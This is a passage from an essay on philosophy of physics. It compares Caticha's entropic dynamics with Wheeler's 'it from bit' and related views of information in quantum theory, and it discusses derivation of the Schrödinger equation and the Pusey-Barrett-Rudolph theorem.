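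Finally, on Caticha's account a patient's disease doesn't depend on the test, whereas in Wheeler's universe there would be no patient without information.

They have a closer connection through the physicist William Wootters, who studied how easily samples can distinguish one set of probabilities from another. If one takes the square roots of the probabilities as the coordinates of an arrow, the angle θ between two arrows measures how distinguishable the sets are:

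cos θ = Σ √(p(x) q(x))

The difference between two probability distributions can be measured as an angle, using the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 75% of the time are 15 degrees apart, and so, to within about a degree, are a coin that lands heads 93% of the time and one that always does. Square roots of probabilities also appear in quantum theory, and Wheeler thought that nobody had done more than William Wootters, who studied this connection, to open a path from information to quantum theory. Caticha builds on the same geometry. But Wheeler doubted that probability could be fundamental, since people invented it and Bayesians may disagree about its values. This is not a problem for Caticha, who treats probabilities as tools for reasoning rather than parts of the world.

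### Objections to "it from bit"

In *The universe is not made of information*, Jaeger (2025) argues that observers' bodies, their instruments and the objects they observe must all exist before anyone can learn anything. No known process leads from data in a mind to a physical world. He adds that a bit requires an agreed code. If the designer of an apparatus dies without explaining what its final states stand for, the apparatus still ends up in one of them, but there is no measurement information. Manzotti's example of an empty desk, which can stand for one bit or two, supports the same point.

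The physicist Julian Barbour reversed the slogan in his essay "Bit from It". A 1 or a 0 means nothing by itself. A click can mean "vertical polarization" only in a laboratory that contains a source, a filter and a detector arranged in a certain way. Shannon's theory likewise starts from a set of possible messages with probabilities, and the messages have to be configurations of something.

The philosopher Christopher Timpson objects to treating "information" as the name of a kind of stuff. In his analysis, a source produces a type of message, and many different objects can be instances of one type. The word "yes", for example, can be ink on paper or a sound in the air. A type isn't an ingredient, so physical objects such as tables can't be made of types.

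Wheeler replied to the complaint that apparatus must come first by proposing a loop in which physics gives rise to observers, observers to information, and information to physics. Flack gives a sympathetic reading of this loop in *And It Is All One to Me*. An answer reduces an observer's uncertainty from one bit to zero, which lets the observer use resources better. This opens up new options, and uncertainty rises again. Flack suggests that the sensations of space and time come out of this cycle. But an observer with resources to use is already a physical thing, so this doesn't answer Jaeger.

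Wheeler's best defence is the weaker claim he made to van Kampen, in which he kept the idea that questions help to determine an object's properties but gave up the idea that they bring the object into existence. Theorems by John Bell and by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker show that measurements can't all reveal values that were there beforehand, unless those values depend on what else experimenters choose to measure. The weaker claim is compatible with Jaeger's view, since he accepts that measured properties may be indeterminate in advance and insists only that the object exists.

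### Zeilinger, Rovelli and Fuchs

Among physicists whose positions lie between Wheeler's and Caticha's, Anton Zeilinger is closest to Wheeler. In 1999 he proposed that the most elementary system carries one bit of information, enough to settle one proposition. If a particle's spin is certain to be "up" along the vertical axis, its only bit is used up, and a measurement along a horizontal axis must give a random result. Two particles have two bits between them, which can settle "their vertical spins match" and "their horizontal spins match". No information is then left for either particle alone, so each gives random results although the pair always agree. This is a neat picture of entanglement, but as Timpson has argued, the principle doesn't explain why there is a second question to ask. A light switch also holds one bit, yet nothing about it is random. Zeilinger also doubts that anyone can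 separate reality from information about it, whereas Caticha separates them from the start.

Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, published in 1996, treats information as a physical correlation. One system has information about another if somebody could use the state of the first to predict something about the second. Any object, even a rock, can therefore be an observer. Rovelli assumes that the relevant information about a system is limited but that new information can always be obtained, so some of the old information must become irrelevant. A system's properties exist only relative to other systems. In a thought experiment by Eugene Wigner, which Jaeger also discusses, a friend in a laboratory sees a definite result while Wigner, outside, still describes the friend and the object as being in a superposition of possible results. For Rovelli both descriptions are right, one relative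 to the friend and the other relative to Wigner. Like Wheeler, he makes properties depend on interactions, but he doesn't require anyone to establish meaning. His notion of information is closer to Shannon's mutual information. It isn't a constraint on belief, because a rock can have information without having beliefs.

Christopher Fuchs's views are closest to Caticha's on belief. In QBism, which Fuchs developed with Carlton Caves and Rüdiger Schack, a quantum state expresses one agent's degrees of belief about what they will experience if they act on the world. The Born rule, the standard formula for quantum probabilities, is a norm for keeping those beliefs consistent. In a measurement, the agent's action helps to bring about the outcome rather than revealing an existing value, an idea that Fuchs takes from Wheeler. By contrast, Caticha (2019), in *The Entropic Dynamics approach to Quantum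 Mechanics*, holds that particles have positions before anyone looks, and that quantum probabilities are objective as well as epistemic, because anyone who calculates different ones will make demonstrably wrong predictions.

### Quantum theory as updating

In his own programme, entropic dynamics, Caticha tries to derive quantum theory by updating beliefs under constraints. In its basic version, particles always have definite positions and move along continuous paths. An electron that passes through a screen with two slits goes through one of them, though we may not know which. The wave function, the central quantity in quantum theory, expresses what an ideally rational agent should believe about the particles' positions.

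For one particle on a line, the agent first needs a prior for a very short step Δx. Caticha uses a bell curve centred on zero, proportional to exp(−αΔx²/2), which makes short steps likely and favours neither direction. With several particles, the prior has no correlations between them. As *The Principle of Minimum Justified Correlation* (2026) points out, correlations, including entanglement, enter only through later constraints.

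The main constraint fixes the expected change in a function φ, which Caticha calls the drift potential. Over a short step, φ changes by its slope φ′ times Δx, so this is an ordinary constraint on an expected value. The ME method multiplies the prior by an exponential factor:

P(Δx) ∝ exp(−αΔx²/2 + α′φ′Δx)

This is the same bell curve with its centre moved to α′φ′/α. The particle therefore tends to drift up the slope of φ, with random fluctuations around the drift.

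The rules of inference don't include time, so Caticha constructs it from the sequence of steps. He defines the duration Δt of a step by setting α′/α equal to Δt/m, which gives the particle an average velocity of φ′/m. The constant m turns out to be the particle's mass. Combining many steps gives an equation for how the probability ρ of each position changes.

But φ also has to change from step to step, and the ME method doesn't determine how. Caticha calls this the central challenge. His solution is to treat ρ and φ as a pair, like position and momentum in ordinary mechanics, and to extend Wootters's way of measuring distance to the pair. He then requires changes over time to preserve both the pairing and the distances. After a small adjustment to φ, one can combine the two into a single complex number for each position:

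ψ = √ρ × e^(iφ/ħ)

This is the wave function, and the requirements lead to the Schrödinger equation, the basic law for how it changes.

The approach also makes measurement less mysterious. In the usual account, a wave function evolves smoothly until a measurement makes it "collapse". *Entropic Dynamics and Quantum "Measurement"* (Caticha, 2022) treats the collapse as only an agent updating probabilities after learning where something is. In this account, every measurement is ultimately of position, such as that of a pointer or a bubble in a chamber. Momentum and energy are properties of the wave function, not of the particle, and the paper suggests calling them "inferables" instead of observables.

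### Spin, relative position and light

Three papers extend the model. *What is ontic and what is epistemic in the Quantum Mechanics* (Caticha, 2025) deals with spin. *Entropic Dynamics approach to Relational Quantum Mechanics* (Caticha and Saleem, 2025) deals with particles that have no absolute position in space. *Entropic Dynamics approach to Quantum Electrodynamics* (Caticha, 2025) adds electromagnetic fields.

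| Subject | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | A definite position and a two-valued variable k; a drift potential for each value of k; a constraint for the external field; a rule for how the two-part wave function changes under rotation | The Pauli equation, which describes a particle such as an electron in a magnetic field |
| Relational mechanics | Definite positions; the assumption that moving or turning all the particles together changes nothing real; a measure of mismatch between successive states | A Schrödinger equation, with conditions on the expected total momentum and angular momentum |
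| Electrodynamics | Particles and a real field; a drift potential for both; a constraint linking each particle to the field where it is; a chosen formula for magnetic energy | Maxwell's equations for the expected fields, conservation of charge, and the usual force between charges |

Caticha calls whatever is real "ontic" and whatever concerns belief "epistemic". In the model of spin, k is ontic, but spin describes how the agent's probabilities change under rotation, so "nothing is spinning". He likewise calls a two-state device in a computer's memory an ontic bit and the unit of Shannon entropy an epistemic bit. He thinks that people who say "information is physical" are often confusing the two.

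Caticha and Saleem use "relational" in a sense that goes back to Leibniz, and warn against confusing it with Rovelli's. They compare each state of the particles with the one just before it, shifting or rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They adapted this method from work that Barbour, who reversed Wheeler's slogan, did with Bruno Bertotti.

In the electrodynamics paper, Caticha treats electric charges as multipliers from the ME calculation, not as a substance attached to particles. He also concludes that photons "are not real", because the word names certain quantum states of the field. Wheeler also denied that a photon is an object travelling to the detector, but he took the detector's click as the only hard fact, whereas Caticha holds that the field exists whether or not a detector clicks.

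### Whether the constraints were chosen to fit

To a large extent they were, and Caticha acknowledges this. In 2019 he wrote that most of the work goes into choosing the constraints, because they introduce the physics. He called the physical origin of the drift potential "at this point unknown". To reproduce quantum behaviour, he also required φ to behave like an angle, so that adding 2π changes nothing. He says that the later treatment of spin explains this condition.

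The programme's history supports the same conclusion. Caticha first determined how φ changes by requiring a certain energy to stay constant, then replaced this with the geometric requirement because the old one fails in curved spacetime. In an earlier model of spin, position was the only real variable. He added k because that model didn't extend well to several particles, and because he hopes k will help explain why two electrons can't share a state. Caticha and Saleem dropped an earlier measure of mismatch that had proved unsatisfactory in practice, and chose the new one partly because it is convenient. None of these changes was improper, but each was made to recover the known equations.

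In the electrodynamics paper, the electric part of the field's energy comes from the entropic steps, given the prior and the definition of time. But the derivation allows many possible magnetic terms, and Caticha selects the familiar one. Without that term, the equation for how the electric field changes would lack the part that makes light waves possible.

Still, entropic dynamics derives some features of quantum mechanics that it doesn't assume. Complex numbers and the linear form of the Schrödinger equation, which allows quantum states to be added together, both follow from the requirement to preserve the pairing and the distances. The same kind of constraint works for particles, spin and fields. But Caticha's comparison of constraints with forces is limited here, because Newton's laws, with a law of gravity, predicted things that nobody had yet observed. Caticha says that entropic dynamics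 agrees completely with experiment because it yields the standard equations, and that the same is true of many other interpretations.

Experiments don't determine how the particles move. They follow jagged paths in some versions of the model and smooth ones in others, and if the fluctuations are removed altogether, the model becomes pilot-wave theory. All of these versions lead to the same Schrödinger equation, so measurements that agree with the equation can't distinguish between them.

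### The Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph theorem

The most serious challenge to treating wave functions as beliefs is a theorem published in 2012 by Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph. It concerns pairs of quantum states that no single measurement can always tell apart, such as vertical and 45-degree polarization. If these states are only beliefs, this limit is easy to explain, because either preparation might leave a photon in the same real condition, just as an ill patient and a healthy one might both test positive.

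Suppose that this ambiguous condition occurs with a probability of at least r, whichever way the photon is prepared. Two photons prepared independently, each in one of the two ways, give four possible combinations. In each combination, both photons are in the ambiguous condition with a probability of at least r². Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph found a joint measurement with four possible outcomes, each of which quantum theory forbids for a different combination. When both photons are ambiguous, nothing about them shows which combination was prepared, yet the measurement must give some outcome, and quantum theory forbids that outcome for one of the combinations. Quantum theory can therefore be right only if r is zero, in which case the real condition of a photon always determines which of the two states it is in. The wave function would therefore correspond to something real.

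The proof assumes that a system has a real condition, that separate preparations give independent conditions, and that those conditions fix the chances of each outcome. The physicist Matthew Leifer describes the result as a strong constraint on such theories that still has loopholes. Caticha uses one of them by accepting that particles have real positions but denying that any law takes them from those positions to the outcome. His theory has only rules for what to expect, and he calls it "a mechanics without a mechanism". *Entropic Dynamics* (2017) adds that such theorems are proofs by contradiction, and so rule out only theories that accept all their assumptions.

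The reply is logically sound, but it has a drawback. Suppose two particles are in the same place, and their wave functions drift in opposite directions. Over many trials, the first kind of particle will turn up more often on the left and the second more often on the right. If position is the only real property of a particle, nothing real about either one accounts for the difference. A doctor's beliefs don't affect how many patients are ill, but here a difference in "belief" always comes with a difference in what happens. Caticha can say that the wave function represents information about a physical situation, such as how the laboratory prepared the particle. But then the preparation has a lasting effect on where the particle turns up while leaving no trace in the particle itself.

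*Do psi-ontology theorems prove that the wave function is not epistemic?* (2019) describes a variant in which a system's wave function comes from a probability distribution that also covers variables outside the system. This might help, because those variables could hold the missing trace. The paper presents the variant as a counterexample to psi-ontology theorems.

Later results raise problems for both sides. *ψ-epistemic interpretations of quantum theory have a measurement problem* shows that all known models of the standard belief-based kind give the wrong updates after measurements on systems with three or more distinguishable states. This is a problem because a simple account of updating was a main attraction of such models. Entropic dynamics isn't a model of this kind, because it has no law connecting real conditions to outcomes. Carcassi, Aidala and Oldofredi (2023), in *On the reality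 of the quantum state once again*, argue that models with a real wave function, as the usual classification defines them, also contradict quantum theory. Their claim needs strong support, because physicists usually put pilot-wave theory in that class, and it reproduces quantum theory's predictions. If they are right, the fault probably lies in the classification.

### What success would support

If entropic dynamics derived the rest of physics or predicted something new, that would be evidence for its constraints and for the methods that turn them into equations. The ME method would account for only part of that success. It supplies the short steps, but the linear Schrödinger equation also depends on the geometric requirement, which isn't a rule for updating beliefs.

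A successful derivation would lend less support to the definition of information. Someone who thinks that information is physical could use the same prior, constraints and geometry, and get the same equations. At most, the derivation would show that physicists can reach quantum theory without treating information as a substance, which would weaken one reason for following Wheeler. Failure wouldn't weaken the definition much either, since a doctor who reads a positive result should move to a probability of 2% whatever the correct account of electrons is.

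The drift potential also fits the definition poorly. A physicist assumes the constraint that the expected change in φ has a certain value, rather than receiving it as a doctor receives a test result. The physicist accepts the constraint because the resulting equations work, so the reason to believe it is the success of quantum theory, which the constraint was supposed to explain.
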